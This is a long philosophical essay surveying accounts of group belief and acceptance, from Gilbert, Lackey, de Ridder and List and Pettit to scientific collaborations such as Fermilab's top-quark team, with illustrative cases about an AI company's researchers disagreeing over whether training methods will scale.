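Simion and her colleagues have a stronger objection, based on cases in which a group seems to know something although nobody has agreed on it. A ship's crew may know their heading and speed even if no one on board has considered the question, because each is busy with one part of the job. A government may know that the budget will run out before the year ends even if its members have never accepted this. People also call groups racist or sexist, even if nobody adopted the bias on purpose. Acceptance is deliberate, at least where there is no belief behind it, so they conclude that it cannot cover such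 cases.

A rejectionist could say that the ship's crew has information and the biased group has habits, but neither has a view. This argument is more convincing for the crew than for the government. In any case, the examples do little to support Gilbert's account, because they involve no joint commitment.

### Views as means to an end

Wray's argument is about what groups want their views for:

1. A group adopts a view as a means to realizing its goals.
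2. Nobody adopts a belief, properly speaking, as a means to their goals.
3. Therefore group views are not beliefs.

He adds that groups would often look irrational if their views were beliefs, because they would seem to change their minds for irrelevant reasons. Suppose the company wants to merge Hanna's team with another, whose leader is certain that current methods will scale. Hanna's team drops its view to make the merger easier, although nobody has learned anything new about training methods. If the team had believed that the methods would fail, it was irrational to stop believing it because of a reorganization. But if the team had taken the claim as a premise for its research, it had good reason to drop the premise when its research plans changed.

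Gilbert's distinction between causes and reasons helps with some cases of this kind. Hanna's team could keep quiet about the merger, as the alliance's delegates did about their governments' motives, and talk only about how the methods perform. The merger would then be a cause of the change but not one of the team's reasons. The distinction does not help with a hiring committee whose members openly say they need a compromise and settle on Alice to get one, because the need for a compromise is then the committee's own reason.

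Defenders of group belief can also point out that people's beliefs do not always follow the evidence or fit together. Wishful thinking, for example, produces real beliefs, as de Ridder notes. Overgaard and Salice mention an anxious visitor to the Skywalk, a viewing platform at the Grand Canyon. She must believe that the platform is safe, or she would not step onto it, but perhaps she also takes it to be unsafe. If so, a group view can still be a belief even if it serves a purpose or clashes with the group's other views. The same point applies to all six contrasts between belief and acceptance for which Gilbert and Pilchman refer to a 2007 survey by the philosopher Kay Mathiesen. Showing that group views lack some of the listed features of belief does not show that groups lack beliefs if people's beliefs sometimes lack the same features.

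Wray's argument survives the comparison with people's lapses because wishful thinking is a fault, whereas the hiring committee has done nothing wrong by the standards of committees. A man who admits that he believes his business will recover only because the thought comforts him has given himself a reason to stop believing it. The committee can record in its minutes that it chose Alice to end a deadlock, and its position is as secure as before.

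Wray's argument works less well for groups that want to find out the truth. In a 2006 passage that de Ridder quotes, Mathiesen calls a group "subjectively epistemically rational" if it aims to hold true views and avoid false ones, and keeps to practices it considers effective for this. When such a group adopts a view as a means to its goals, it is trying to get the answer right. Wray could still call the view an acceptance, but he could no longer expect it to change often for reasons unrelated to its truth.

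De Ridder objects that Mathiesen's condition would be circular as part of a definition of group belief, because it already mentions a view the group holds. He also notes that she leaves open whether it is a condition for belief or for acceptances that aim at truth. These problems matter to anyone who wants a definition, but they matter less to someone deciding whether to rely on what a group says, who can find out what the group is trying to do, and how, before deciding what to call its views.

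### How much of the dispute is about words

Gilbert and Pilchman think the debate has reached something of a stalemate, and that the two sides disagree about how to categorize something they both recognize. In "What Really Divides Gilbert and the Rejectionists?", published in ProtoSociology, Wray argues that the two sides have not agreed on which background assumptions one may make when explaining what people mean by group belief. One example is whether a theory of individual belief carries over to groups. Wray still considered rejectionism a viable account.

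That makes a large part of the dispute verbal. If Gilbert and Wray both watched the meeting at which Hanna's team settled its view, they could agree on everything that happened, on who may contradict the view afterwards and in what words, and on what each of the five privately thinks. Gilbert would still say the team believes current methods will not scale, Wray would say it accepts this, and watching more meetings would not help them settle the matter.

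The choice between "belief" and "acceptance" seems to matter little for group knowledge and responsibility, because rejectionists find a substitute for belief in both cases. Most philosophers have held that knowing something involves believing it, so groups without beliefs would seem to know nothing. Hakli avoids this result by letting acceptance take the place of belief in group knowledge. Overgaard and Salice make a similar concession about responsibility, writing that whether to hold a group accountable may depend less on whether it literally has beliefs than on whether it has states that function in much the same way.

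Whether a group's view can be counted on to follow the evidence is a substantive question, not a verbal one. Suppose again that Obi finds good evidence that current methods do scale. If the team's view works as a belief should, his result will tend to change it, however inconvenient that is, and the merger will not. If the view serves the team's other purposes, the merger may change it and Obi's result may make no difference. An outsider needs to know which to expect before treating "we think current methods will not scale" as evidence about the methods.

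How closely a group's position follows the evidence varies from group to group, and need not depend on whether the position is called belief or acceptance. Simion and colleagues describe a jury that weighs the evidence by the highest standards and finds the accused innocent, although prejudice keeps every juror from privately believing it. A rejectionist will say that the jury merely accepts his innocence. But the verdict is a better guide to whether he did it than the jurors' beliefs are, because only the verdict followed the evidence.

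## Accounts that tie group belief to truth, and accounts without joint commitment

The jurors in that example reached the conclusion the evidence supported without believing it. Jennifer Lackey, an American philosopher, starts instead from groups whose members know the truth but agree to say something else. She argues that Gilbert's account cannot distinguish such a group's beliefs from its lies.

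Lackey's main example is a lightly fictionalized version of the tobacco company Philip Morris. As she describes it on Oxford University Press's blog, every director believes that smoking is addictive and linked to lung cancer. Because so much money is at stake, they openly agree on the official position that smoking is neither highly addictive nor harmful, and the company's advertisements repeat this. Lying requires stating what one believes to be false, but on Gilbert's account the directors' agreement gives the company the belief that smoking is harmless, so its advertisements are sincere.

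In another of Lackey's examples, which de Ridder retells, environmental groups complain that the dispersants BP is spraying on an oil spill are toxic. BP's managers agree among themselves that the dispersants are safe. They don't care whether this is true, because they only want to protect the company's money and reputation. Lackey calls this bullshit, in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of talk without concern for whether it is true. On Gilbert's account, BP believes that the dispersants are safe.

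A defender of Gilbert could say that the tobacco directors first committed themselves to the truth about smoking and then to hiding it, but nothing in the story requires the earlier commitment. Although the directors share an opinion about smoking, Gilbert herself holds that a shared opinion is not enough for a group belief. The defense also doesn't fit the BP case, because BP's managers had no earlier view to hide.

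Lackey also objects that a jointly accepted view can depend on how much time the group has. In one of her examples, which Richard Pettigrew discusses in *Believing is said of groups in many ways* (2021), most members of a group expect the horse Cisco to win a race, and the rest expect Whiskey to. The race is about to start, so they settle on Jasper, everyone's second choice. With more time, the majority would have persuaded the others to choose Cisco. Pettigrew replies that individual beliefs depend on time too, since someone who has to judge a job candidate in a hurry may fall back on biases. But the hurried judge does think the candidate is incompetent, whereas nobody in the group thinks Jasper will win. So this objection, like the one about lying, is based on the missing connection between the group's view and what any member thinks is true.

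### Trusting the procedure

De Ridder tries to supply that connection by adding a truth condition to Gilbert's account. Lackey had argued that no such condition could work, partly because wishful thinking produces real beliefs without being sensitive to truth. De Ridder answers that belief doesn't require sensitivity to truth. A wishful thinker's belief still seems true to her, and a group belief needs something that corresponds to this.

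He first considers requiring all the operative members to believe the claim themselves. Neither company would then count as believing its claim, since none of the directors believed that smoking was harmless and none of the managers believed that the dispersants were safe. But this makes shared belief necessary again, which Gilbert introduced joint commitment to avoid.

His final version is about how the group reached its view. A group believes p if and only if its operative members

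1. are jointly committed to believing p as a body, and
2. each believe that the procedure by which they formed this commitment is reliable, meaning that it is likely to lead to a true answer.

For de Ridder, a procedure includes who takes part, how they decide, and what the question is about, so a board might trust its votes on budgets but not on medicine. The members also have to trust what goes into the procedure. People who think majority voting usually works may still doubt a vote they take after drinking heavily at dinner. Members need not have studied the procedure's record, or even thought about it, as long as they would call the procedure reliable if asked and have no reason to think otherwise. They can also be wrong about its reliability. Members who have talked each other into an extreme opinion satisfy the condition if they think their discussion was a good way to find the answer.

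De Ridder gives the example of a philosophy department that wants to know whether joining a larger school would help it survive budget cuts. Its members share what they know, correct misunderstandings, score the pros and cons in a table, and adopt the higher-scoring answer. They all consider this a reliable way to combine their knowledge, so the department believes the answer.

The tobacco directors and the oil managers fail this reliability condition because they knew they weren't trying to find out the truth. The hiring committee believes that Alice is the best candidate if its members think voting is a reliable way to identify the best candidate, but not if they voted only because the rules required it or to avoid a quarrel. Hanna's team of five clearly fails, because Obi nodded at a claim he thinks is false and so can hardly regard a round of nodding as a reliable way to find out whether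 training methods will scale.

A reviewer of de Ridder's paper suggested a harder case. The directors of a tobacco company have excellent evidence that smoking increases the risk of heart disease, and they want to hide it. They find a respected academic who doubts the link, and they decide that the company will believe whatever he says. He is generally reliable, so they seem to satisfy the condition while plainly lying. De Ridder replies that whether the company believes him depends on how reliable the directors think he is on this topic. If they consider their own evidence stronger, they don't regard deferring to him as reliable here, and the company doesn't believe what he says. If they think he must know something they don't, the company does believe him, and most of the directors will probably change their own minds too.

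This pressure to change one's mind makes divergence cases rare. A member who trusts the procedure has a reason to believe its result, just as she has a reason to believe a reliable friend. She can still hold out if she thinks a good procedure went wrong this time, perhaps because the others misunderstood her, or if she can't bring herself to believe the result. The jurors whose prejudice kept them from believing their own verdict could be in that last position. De Ridder denies that he has returned to the summative account, on which a group believes something because its members do. He thinks the members usually come to believe it because the group does.

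The condition also lets him answer the argument that group views are voluntary and beliefs are not. People cannot choose to regard a procedure as reliable, so a group cannot choose to satisfy the condition. Its members might pick a voting rule because they already know how the vote will go, but individuals have this indirect control too. For example, someone whose like-minded friends all became vegetarians after reading a certain book can expect the book to persuade her. She can influence her beliefs by deciding whether to read it, even though she cannot choose what she will believe afterwards.

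Unlike an individual, a group can look at the evidence and then decline to form any view. De Ridder doubts that this matters, because if neuroscience gave people a way to stop their beliefs from forming, the ones they let form would still be beliefs. An opponent might object that the joint commitment is still a voluntary act, whatever the members think of the procedure. But a voluntary act can depend on something people can't choose. Getting married is voluntary, for example, but people can't marry for love at will because they can't choose to be in love.

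De Ridder concludes that genuine group belief is rarer than Gilbert's followers thought. He and the rejectionists can agree that most compromises and official lines are not group beliefs, but they still disagree about groups that are trying to get the answer right and think they have a good way to do it.

### Settling a question

Townsend revises the joint commitment. In Gilbert's account, the parties commit themselves to doing something, believing as a body, and people can have all sorts of reasons for doing something. In Townsend's version of the tobacco example, the company commits itself to believing that smoking does not cause cancer because it sees that the belief would be good for business, without considering whether smoking does cause cancer.

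On Townsend's account, people collectively believe p if and only if they are "jointly committed to p as true". He draws on the philosopher Pamela Hieronymi, who argues that anyone who settles for themselves whether p is true thereby believes p. If others challenge the belief, the person has to answer with reasons that bear on whether p is true. A person can, however, suppose p for the sake of argument without settling whether it is true.

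The alliance that stopped believing in its bombing campaign meets Townsend's condition, because the delegates discussed whether bombing would work, not whether they should keep believing in it. Roz and Mark probably don't meet it. Roz agreed only to avoid an argument, so they never settled whether a defensive war can be justified. Townsend admits that this means overruling what people would ordinarily say about such cases.

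Townsend and de Ridder would probably disagree about the alliance. All three delegates arrived wanting the bombing to stop, and it is hard to imagine them describing a short talk among themselves as a reliable way to judge whether it was working. If they would not, then on de Ridder's account the alliance has only accepted that bombing is unlikely to work. Townsend's condition is easier to meet, and may be too easy. People who have already decided what to say can still go through the steps of an inquiry, so he needs a way to distinguish this from actually settling a question.

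### Members' beliefs and their grounds

Lackey's account of group belief does not require joint commitment. Graf's (2021) review of her book *The Epistemology of Groups* quotes her definition in full. A group believes p if and only if a significant percentage of its operative members believe p and their grounds for believing it do not seriously conflict when combined. By this definition, the tobacco company believes that smoking is dangerous and lies when it says otherwise.

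Lackey explains the requirement about grounds with a prison example in The Philosophers' Magazine's *when do groups know*. Ninety-nine guards know that only Alan, Bart or Chris could be planning an escape. A third of them believe that only Alan is planning one, a third that only Bart is, and a third that only Chris is. All 99 therefore believe that someone is planning an escape, but for each of the three suspects, 66 guards believe that it isn't him. If a group believes whatever most of its members believe, the guards as a group believe that someone is planning an escape and that it isn't Alan, Bart or Chris, even though they know it could only be one of those three. Lackey uses the example to discuss when group beliefs are justified, but the same problem arises for group belief itself. On her account the guards have no group belief that someone is planning an escape, because their grounds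 conflict.

Critics have mostly attacked this requirement. Pettigrew describes a scientific community in which everyone believes the same theory. Half its members think the theory is simpler than its rival and care most about simplicity. The other half think it is more complicated but explains more, and care most about explanation. Their grounds contradict each other, yet the community funds research based on the theory, teaches it from textbooks and hires people who can work on it. It would be strange to explain all this without saying the community believes the theory. Nagel (2023), in *New Frontiers in Epistemic Evaluation*, suggests that conflicting grounds may make a group's belief irrational without preventing the group from having it, as happens when one person's beliefs clash.

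Pettigrew also argues that Lackey's account fails her own test. He imagines eleven tobacco directors who all believe that smoking causes cancer. Six remember the research correctly, while the other five misremember it and blame a chemical that tobacco doesn't contain. If the company then denies that smoking causes cancer, it is surely lying. But the directors' grounds conflict, so on Lackey's account the company never believed that smoking causes cancer.

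Nagel has a different worry, about a tobacco company that enlarges its board with people who sincerely think smoking is harmless, until they greatly outnumber the directors who know better. On Lackey's account the company would then believe what it advertises, but Nagel thinks it would be just as much to blame as before. In an online discussion of Lackey's 2020 paper, the philosopher Liam Kofi Bright makes a similar point about a group with a bad way of forming its views. If the trickster Anansi magically made its members believe the results, Bright thinks their procedure would be just as bad. These examples weaken Lackey's case for choosing a theory of group belief by asking when groups are to blame, and they suggest that sincerity is a poor sign of a reliable procedure, but they don't show that she is wrong about belief.

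Lackey says that compromises like the choice of Alice are official positions, not beliefs. Shokri objects that this makes group belief too rare, and proposes that group belief requires a sufficient majority of members to believe "given our group's considerations, p" and to be aware that they share this belief. Each member of the hiring committee can think someone else is better and still believe that, given the committee's situation, Alice is the best choice. This works well for choices but less well for factual claims, because a group's need to agree can be a reason to choose Alice but has no bearing on whether training methods will scale.

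### Groups as agents

In *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Philip Pettit start from the idea of an agent, which they define as anything that has goals, represents its surroundings, and acts on those representations to pursue its goals. A simple robot can do this, and so can a suitably organized group. According to Graf, List and Pettit hold that a group's attitudes depend entirely on what its members contribute, although the group is an agent in its own right.

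An agent needs a fairly consistent set of views to act on, and majority voting does not always produce one. Lackey and Pettigrew both discuss a board of three who know that smoking is safe only if it causes none of three diseases:

| | Does it cause lung cancer? | Does it cause emphysema? | Does it cause heart disease? | Is it safe? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First member | No | Yes | No | No |
| Second member | Yes | No | No | No |
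| Third member | No | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | No | No | No | No |

Each member's views are consistent, but for each disease a majority says that smoking doesn't cause it, and a majority also says that smoking isn't safe. Pettit's solution is to let the majority decide about each disease and then deduce from those decisions whether smoking is safe. The group then believes that smoking is safe, although every member believes that it isn't. In *Three kinds of collective attitudes*, List suggests that such a procedure gives a group the attitudes it might rationally endorse if it acted as an agent.

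Nobody made a compromise or a joint commitment to reach this answer. Pettigrew points out that the group also cannot choose its answer at will, because it can change its view only by changing what its members believe. Lackey still objects that if these three directed a tobacco company and announced that smoking was safe, they would be lying. Pettigrew suspects that this reaction comes partly from what people know about real tobacco companies, so he recasts the three as the scientific committee of a public health organization.

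He finds a different problem, which is that the yes-or-no vote in Pettit's procedure ignores how sure the voters are. Suppose the stakes are so high that committee members must be more than 95% sure that smoking doesn't cause a disease before they believe it. Misleading evidence has left each member 99% sure about two of the diseases and 93% sure about the third, which is a different disease for each member. Nobody can then be more than 93% sure that smoking is safe, so nobody believes it. The committee's average confidence about each disease is (99 + 99 + 93) / 3, or 97%. If the members treat the three risks as independent, the committee's confidence that smoking causes none of the diseases is 0.97 × 0.97 × 0.97, or a little over 91%. That is too low for belief, but on Pettit's procedure the committee believes that smoking is safe. The same multiplication would apply if an AI company judged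 a model safe because separate teams had each ruled out one danger.

Tollefsen judges whether a group has a belief by how the group behaves rather than by how it reaches its views. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that attributing beliefs to groups helps people predict what the groups will do, which is some evidence, though not proof, that such talk is more than metaphor. Nagel's example of Google fits this approach. She used its services to find a restaurant, travel there and return to her hotel, and she thinks Google knows where she had dinner, although probably no employee looked. Google's later behaviour towards her changed as a result. On Lackey's account, Google has no such belief unless its software counts as an operative member, a possibility Nagel raises.

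Bill Wringe, who moderated the online discussion, suggested that behaviour could also expose the tobacco company. It looks for evidence to confuse the debate and lobbies doctors, which makes sense only if it thinks smoking is harmful. Lackey answered that very good liars behave just like believers. She added that believers don't always act on their beliefs. She thinks scuba diving is safe and lets her daughter take classes, but fear sometimes stops her from diving herself. Both points are fair, but most liars are not that good. A company that hides something has to keep track of what it is hiding, which usually affects what it does in private.

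### More than one kind of belief

Perhaps these philosophers are describing different things. List distinguishes three kinds of group attitude. Only a group that is an agent can have "corporate" attitudes, but even train passengers can have the two looser kinds. One is a summary of the members' opinions, which may exist only for the person who makes it, and the other is an opinion the members openly share.

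Broncano-Berrocal distinguishes three senses in which a single company can believe something, using Facebook and remote work as his example. If a significant percentage of everyone in the company thinks remote work is efficient, the company has a "dominant" belief that it is. If a significant percentage of the directors and major shareholders think so, it has an "operative" belief. If the people who think so have enough weight to determine the company's position, it has an "authorized" belief. These beliefs can conflict, since most employees might think remote work is efficient while most directors disagree, and Mark Zuckerberg might overrule the directors. Someone who says "Facebook believes in remote work" could then be right in one sense and wrong in another. In all three senses, though, at least some members must hold the belief. Broncano-Berrocal does not want to add group views that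 no member believes, because he doubts that the different kinds would then have enough in common to all be called "belief".

Pettigrew is more permissive, and he chooses a sense of "belief" to suit the purpose of attributing it. A historian who writes that in 1916 Russia believed Rasputin was dishonest is summarizing what most Russians thought. Someone explaining why a university underpays women may attribute a belief to the institution that few people in it hold. In court, the right sense depends on the remedy. A fine makes sense if most of the board believed what the company denied, because shareholders will put pressure on the board. If the company's procedures produced the belief, ordering the company to change them makes more sense.

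Pluralism resolves some merely apparent disagreements, but it also makes a sentence like "the company believes p" less informative, because the listener has to ask which sense of "believes" the speaker means.

### When leaders and staff disagree

Suppose an AI company has five directors and several hundred researchers. The directors discuss a report and vote that current training methods will scale. Four of them believe this, but most of the researchers believe the methods will fail. The company publishes the sentence "We think current methods will scale" but spends most of its alignment budget on finding replacements.

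| Account | Does the company believe that current methods will scale? |
|---|---|
| Summative, counting everyone | No. It believes that they will fail. |
| Gilbert | Yes, if its members have authorized the directors to decide what it believes. |
| De Ridder | Yes, if the directors are also confident that their way of deciding gets questions like this one right. |
| Townsend | Yes, if the directors were settling whether the methods will scale, and not whether it would be useful to say so. |
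| Lackey | Yes, if the directors are the operative members and the four believers' grounds fit together. |
| List and Pettit | Yes, if the vote gives the company a view that it reasons from and acts on. |
| Tollefsen | Perhaps not. The budget is easier to explain if it doubts the methods. |
| Broncano-Berrocal | In the authorized sense, yes. In the dominant sense, it believes that they will fail. |

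On Lackey's account, what the company believes depends largely on who its operative members are. If the company leaves technical questions to its senior researchers, and most of them think the methods will fail, then the company believes the methods will fail, whatever the directors voted for.

De Ridder counts only what the directors think of their procedure, but the researchers' dissent can change what they think. A director who knows that most of the company's specialists disagree has a reason to doubt that five directors can settle the question by voting on the basis of a report. If she loses confidence in the vote, the company no longer believes that its methods will scale, even if she still believes it herself. If nobody tells her about the dissent, she may stay confident, and the company then continues to believe it. So a badly informed board can find it easier to satisfy de Ridder's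 condition.

The budget is weaker evidence than it seems. A company that was 80% sure its current methods would scale might still spend most of its alignment money on replacements, because it would be in serious trouble if the current methods didn't scale. Tollefsen's approach would require looking at more of what the company does, such as whether it keeps using those methods on its most capable models.

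## Whether scientists must believe what their team publishes

Research teams are a good test of these accounts because people expect them to publish what the evidence supports, but their members often disagree about what that is. In the early 1990s almost 400 physicists were using the Collider Detector at Fermilab, a laboratory outside Chicago, to look for the top quark, a particle that theory predicted but nobody had found. Their evidence was statistical, in that certain particles turned up more often than they would have without top quarks. A review of the philosopher Kent Staley's book *The Evidence for the Top Quark* describes how the physicists chose a title for their paper. The optimists wanted "Discovery of the Top Quark", while the sceptics thought it was too early to claim a discovery and wanted "Search for the Top Quark". The group settled on "Evidence for the Top Quark", and announced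 that it had "observed" the particle only after a second run of collisions and more negotiation.

The hiring committee that chose Alice also compromised, but all its members thought its claim was false. The optimists at Fermilab already believed the weaker claim in the title, since anyone who thinks that data prove a particle exists also thinks that they are evidence for it. The sceptics could believe it too, if they thought the data favoured the top quark but did not prove that it existed. So a team can bargain over its wording for practical reasons and still agree on a sentence that all its members believe.

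Staley calls groups like this one "evidential collaborations", and in 2007 he wrote about the mix of epistemic and pragmatic considerations in their group beliefs. Members may also start from conflicting assumptions. Staley's *Evidence and Justification in Groups with Conflicting Background Beliefs* (2010) proposes that such a group's conclusion is justified if the data are evidence for it, whatever anyone thinks of them, and if that evidence is secure. Judging its security involves considering what might be true for all the group knows. For example, if a few physicists suspect that a simulation is unreliable, the others can check whether the result would hold even if it were, without first agreeing on whether it is.

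### Teams and whole fields

In 2000, Gilbert applied her account to science, arguing that whole scientific communities have beliefs of their own and that these beliefs can slow science down. A scientist who has privately given up her field's theory still owes it to her colleagues not to deny it flatly, and they may rebuke or even ostracize her if she does. *Collective Beliefs and the Nature of Scientific Knowledge* (Gaboardi 2025) reports that Gilbert adds another reason for silence, which is that the scientist may value the group and fear that open dissent would break it up. A field could therefore keep a theory that most of its members no longer believe. Outsiders have made fewer of these commitments, which would explain why change sometimes comes from them.

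In *Community Beliefs and Scientific Change*, Line Edslev Andersen (2017) defends a simpler explanation of the outsiders' success. Training teaches scientists to see problems in certain ways, so people with different training have an advantage when a problem needs a different approach. The historical record can't easily rule out either explanation. Scientists would resist evidence against a claim in their textbooks even if they had made no commitment to it, because much of their work relies on it. Any resistance that joint commitment adds will be hard to detect. Melinda Fagan (2011) came to a similar conclusion.

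Line Andersen also points out that if communities commit themselves as easily as Gilbert thinks, they have presumably also committed themselves to good research practice, which includes sharing evidence against accepted theories. A scientist who finds such evidence must then violate one of the two commitments, and there is no obvious reason for her to hide the evidence. Gilbert could reply that the scientist can keep both by reporting her result and saying she personally doubts the theory. But if members are free to do that, their commitment to the theory holds science back only to the extent that it discourages them from looking for contrary evidence.

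Some resistance may even be useful. Gaboardi compares Gilbert's collective beliefs with the historian Thomas Kuhn's "disciplinary matrix", the theories, assumptions, values and model solutions that members of a field are committed to. Kuhn thought this commitment leads scientists to study a narrow range of problems in great depth, and so to find the anomalies that eventually overturn the theory. This gives a field a reason to resist change for a while, but only if its members keep testing the theory.

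Wray objected in 2007 that fields do not have views of this kind. He relied on the sociologist Émile Durkheim's distinction between two ways societies hold together. With organic solidarity, people depend on each other because they do different jobs, like the organs of a body, while with mechanical solidarity, they hold together because they think alike. Wray argued that only a group with organic solidarity, organized to pursue a goal, can have a view that differs from its members' opinions. A research team is organized this way and a field is not, so a field's view is just what most of its members think.

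The same distinction can lead to the opposite conclusion. Palermos (2022), in *Collaborative knowledge*, reports that the philosopher Alexander Bird sees organic solidarity in the whole scientific community, because its members divide the work and depend on each other's results. For Bird, the community can know that Fermat's last theorem is true even though few of its members had any part in proving it. But Bird does not think the community can make joint commitments, so his argument does little to support Gilbert's view.

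In *Science as collective knowledge* (2008), Kristina Rolin sides with Gilbert against Wray, but finds that Gilbert never explains why a scientific community would want a belief of its own. Rolin's explanation is that scientists constantly use assumptions they could not defend themselves. An ecologist, for example, may use a statistical method that she only partly understands. If her community is jointly committed to the method, its statisticians have to defend it against any reasonable challenge, and she can use it responsibly. Line Andersen doubts that everyone in a field would take on such obligations for an assumption, and asks how they would decide which assumptions to commit to. The ecologist may also need less than Rolin thinks, since she can rely on the method as long as statisticians are able and willing to defend it, whether or not they are obliged to.

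Line Andersen allows that fields form collective beliefs in rare cases. Her best example is a 1994 conference on ulcers held by the US National Institutes of Health. Researchers had proposed that bacteria cause ulcers, and doctors needed to know how to treat their patients. The organizers chose a panel of 14 experts who were not known for taking a side. The panel heard 22 researchers with differing views, took comments from the audience, and then deliberated in private. Its members probably did not all agree with everything in the statement they issued, but they let it stand as the panel's view. Andersen finds it plausible that the wider field tacitly let it stand too, because the panel was fairly neutral and researchers had a chance to speak up. However, the statement described itself as a "snapshot in time", so it gave nobody much reason to ignore later evidence.

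Alban Bouvier is more sceptical in *Passive Consensus and Active Commitment in the Sciences* (2010). He re-examined the ulcer case along with the Copenhagen school of quantum mechanics and the Austrian school of economics. He concluded that Gilbert's account needs to distinguish several kinds of joint commitment, and that its requirement of common knowledge is hard to meet even in Gilbert's weak form. He also seriously doubts that implicit joint commitments are possible.

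The ulcer conference shows why common knowledge is hard to achieve in a large group. The five members of Hanna's alignment team could see each other nod when they agreed that current training methods will not scale. But an ulcer researcher who read the panel's statement and said nothing could not tell whether her silent colleagues agreed with it, objected to it, or had never read it. Even the Fermilab collaboration was too large for each physicist to know what all the others had consented to. A large team can get around this if its members agree in advance to a procedure for approving papers, as in Gilbert's authorizing commitments, but fields rarely have such a procedure.

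Khalifa and Goldberg's *Do Scientific Communities Understand?* (2025) suggests treating sentences such as "the medical community understands how the virus spreads" as loose talk, without attributing any attitude to the community. Such a sentence conveys that at least one member understands the matter, partly thanks to the community, and has communicated this in accordance with the community's norms. Khalifa and Goldberg accept the surprising consequence that one could aptly say astronomers understood planetary orbits in 1543, when Copernicus published his theory, although most of them rejected it. This would be a poor way to interpret "the company believes", since one well-informed employee would be enough. Khalifa and Goldberg do not suggest it, because they write only about understanding in whole fields. They leave open what to say about laboratories and groups of co-authors.

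### Conclusions that nobody can check alone

Most of these philosophers allow that a research team can have a view of its own, but they differ about how it forms one. Hanne Andersen's case study *Joint Acceptance and Scientific Change* (2010) describes a group of scientists who jointly accepted a new claim and later agreed to revise claims they had accepted before. They all accepted the same overall conceptual structure, but the details were spread among members with different expertise. Andersen calls this a "heterogeneous conceptual consensus" and finds that it can hold back change.

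Her account fits specialist teams better than Gilbert's simplest examples do. When Mark and Roz agreed about defensive wars, both understood what they were agreeing to. In a team of specialists, each member may agree to a sentence whose full meaning and evidence no single member knows, which makes it harder to say what each of them believes. A statistician may believe the team's paper is right as most people believe a doctor's diagnosis, because she trusts her colleagues and has checked her own part.

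De Ridder argued in 2014, well before he amended Gilbert's account, that a team's knowledge is collective because its members divide the work. As Palermos summarizes his view, scientific knowledge requires a reliable inquiry and an understanding that the inquiry was reliable. Often no single member has this understanding of the whole project, but the members have it together. De Ridder did not think joint commitment could explain such knowledge, partly because a scientist with good reasons to reject her team's view has no duty to keep quiet about it.

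Palermos used to agree that the division of labour was enough, but now thinks that teams need joint commitments as well. He starts from an example that psychologists made up, in which guests ask a married couple, Rudy and Lulu, where they got their stuffed goose. Rudy remembers that they were in British Columbia, Lulu remembers a lake, Rudy remembers fruit stands, and Lulu then names the place, Peachland. They can do this because each knows roughly what the other is likely to remember, and because they share a language and a good deal of background knowledge, all of which scientists who work together also need.

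But common knowledge does not stop people from changing their minds, and a project can fail if its members keep reopening basic questions. So Palermos thinks that members must also jointly commit to certain assumptions, standards and methods for as long as the project lasts. For example, a team of astrophysicists would be entitled to rebuke a colleague who denied one of the postulates of special relativity. When a team relies on new and controversial results, its members may also need to commit to the reasons for these results, so that outsiders' doubts do not distract them.

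It isn't clear that the astrophysicists are enforcing a commitment. They would probably be just as impatient with a stranger who denied the postulate at a conference, even though he had made no commitment to them. The advice about outsiders' doubts is also risky, since some of those doubts will be justified. Line Andersen and Hanne Andersen have argued that small groups can dissolve their joint commitments fairly easily, because members can often break them without rebuke once circumstances change. That would reduce the risk, but also make the commitments less useful for holding a team together.

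Palermos's most useful claim is that a team's conclusion can count as collective knowledge without the team jointly committing itself to it. The team does need joint commitments to other claims, which its members take for granted while they work. He compares some of these to the "hard core" of a research programme, the philosopher Imre Lakatos's term for assumptions that scientists have decided not to question. Those commitments look like acceptances, since the team adopts them to get on with its research and may have little evidence for them. The conclusion can still be a belief if the team was ready to conclude whatever the data supported. A team may therefore believe some sentences in a paper and only accept others.

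Hanna's team might assume, for example, that a model's behaviour in tests is a good guide to its behaviour in use, and then find that a training method stops working on larger models. Its members may all believe the finding, but any who accept the assumption without believing it should be less confident about what the finding means outside the laboratory.

### Publishing without believing

Dang and Bright (2021), in *Scientific conclusions need not be accurate, justified, or believed by their authors*, go further and deny that scientists have to believe even their main conclusions. Philosophers have variously proposed that people should assert only what is true, what they know, what they have good reason to believe, or what they believe. Dang and Bright argue that none of these rules applies when scientists announce results to other scientists.

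Dang and Bright imagine a scientist, Zahra, who spends months investigating a new hypothesis using the best methods in her field. She knows existing research counts against her hypothesis on balance, and she does not believe she has proved it. She still writes a paper advocating it. The reviewers are sceptical but find the work sound, so the journal publishes it. Later research shows the hypothesis was false. Dang and Bright think Zahra behaved exactly as a scientist should.

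Their historical example is the physicist William Henry Bragg. Between 1907 and 1912, Bragg argued in print that X-rays and gamma rays consist of particles, each made of a positive and a negative charge bound together. He wrote to *Nature* in 1908 that experiments had proved gamma rays are material, and that the same was "almost surely" true of X-rays. But in 1910 he told a colleague privately that his theory was just the best model available and that he had "no right to claim more". A 1912 experiment ruled out his theory by showing that X-rays diffract, as waves do. By then his papers had prompted much research on X-rays, and in 1915 he won a Nobel Prize for work that grew out of his earlier research.

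Dang and Bright argue that science needs people like Bragg. His rival, Charles Barkla, worked with lower-energy X-rays, which behaved more like waves, while Bragg's behaved more like particles. They could not both be right about what X-rays are, but physicists learned from the conflict that the way they produced X-rays affected the rays' energy. Dang and Bright also argue that many results at the frontier of research turn out to be false, so a scientist who knows this may reasonably doubt her own conclusion, however careful she has been. A rule that she must believe it before publishing would favour colleagues who did not know how often such results are false, or who were arrogant enough to think themselves exceptions.

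Dang and Bright suggest instead that scientists may publish a conclusion if their own properly conducted study, together with the earlier work their field expects them to consider, would justify believing it. This rule comes close to describing acceptance. Zahra sets aside some of what she knows and reports what the rest supports, although the evidence restricts what she may say much more than it restricts a trial lawyer. If Dang and Bright are right, publication is weak evidence that any of a paper's authors, or the team itself, believes its conclusion.

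Scientists may still believe most of what they publish. *Is Scientific Theory Commitment Doxastic or Practical* (2003) presents empirical evidence that scientists who are committed to a theory believe it, rather than just following a policy of acting as if it were true. This is compatible with Dang and Bright's argument, which is about what scientists are allowed to do.

Buckwalter (2022), in *The Belief Norm of Academic Publishing*, defends the rule that authors should believe their central claims. Beliefs respond to evidence, so a claim is at least slightly more likely to be true if its author believes it. Readers also have to trust authors about much that they cannot check. Zahra could still publish under this rule by claiming only that her study supports the hypothesis. Buckwalter notes that Bragg hedged some of his claims in this way, and reads the 1910 letter as a sign that Bragg felt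 bound by the rule.

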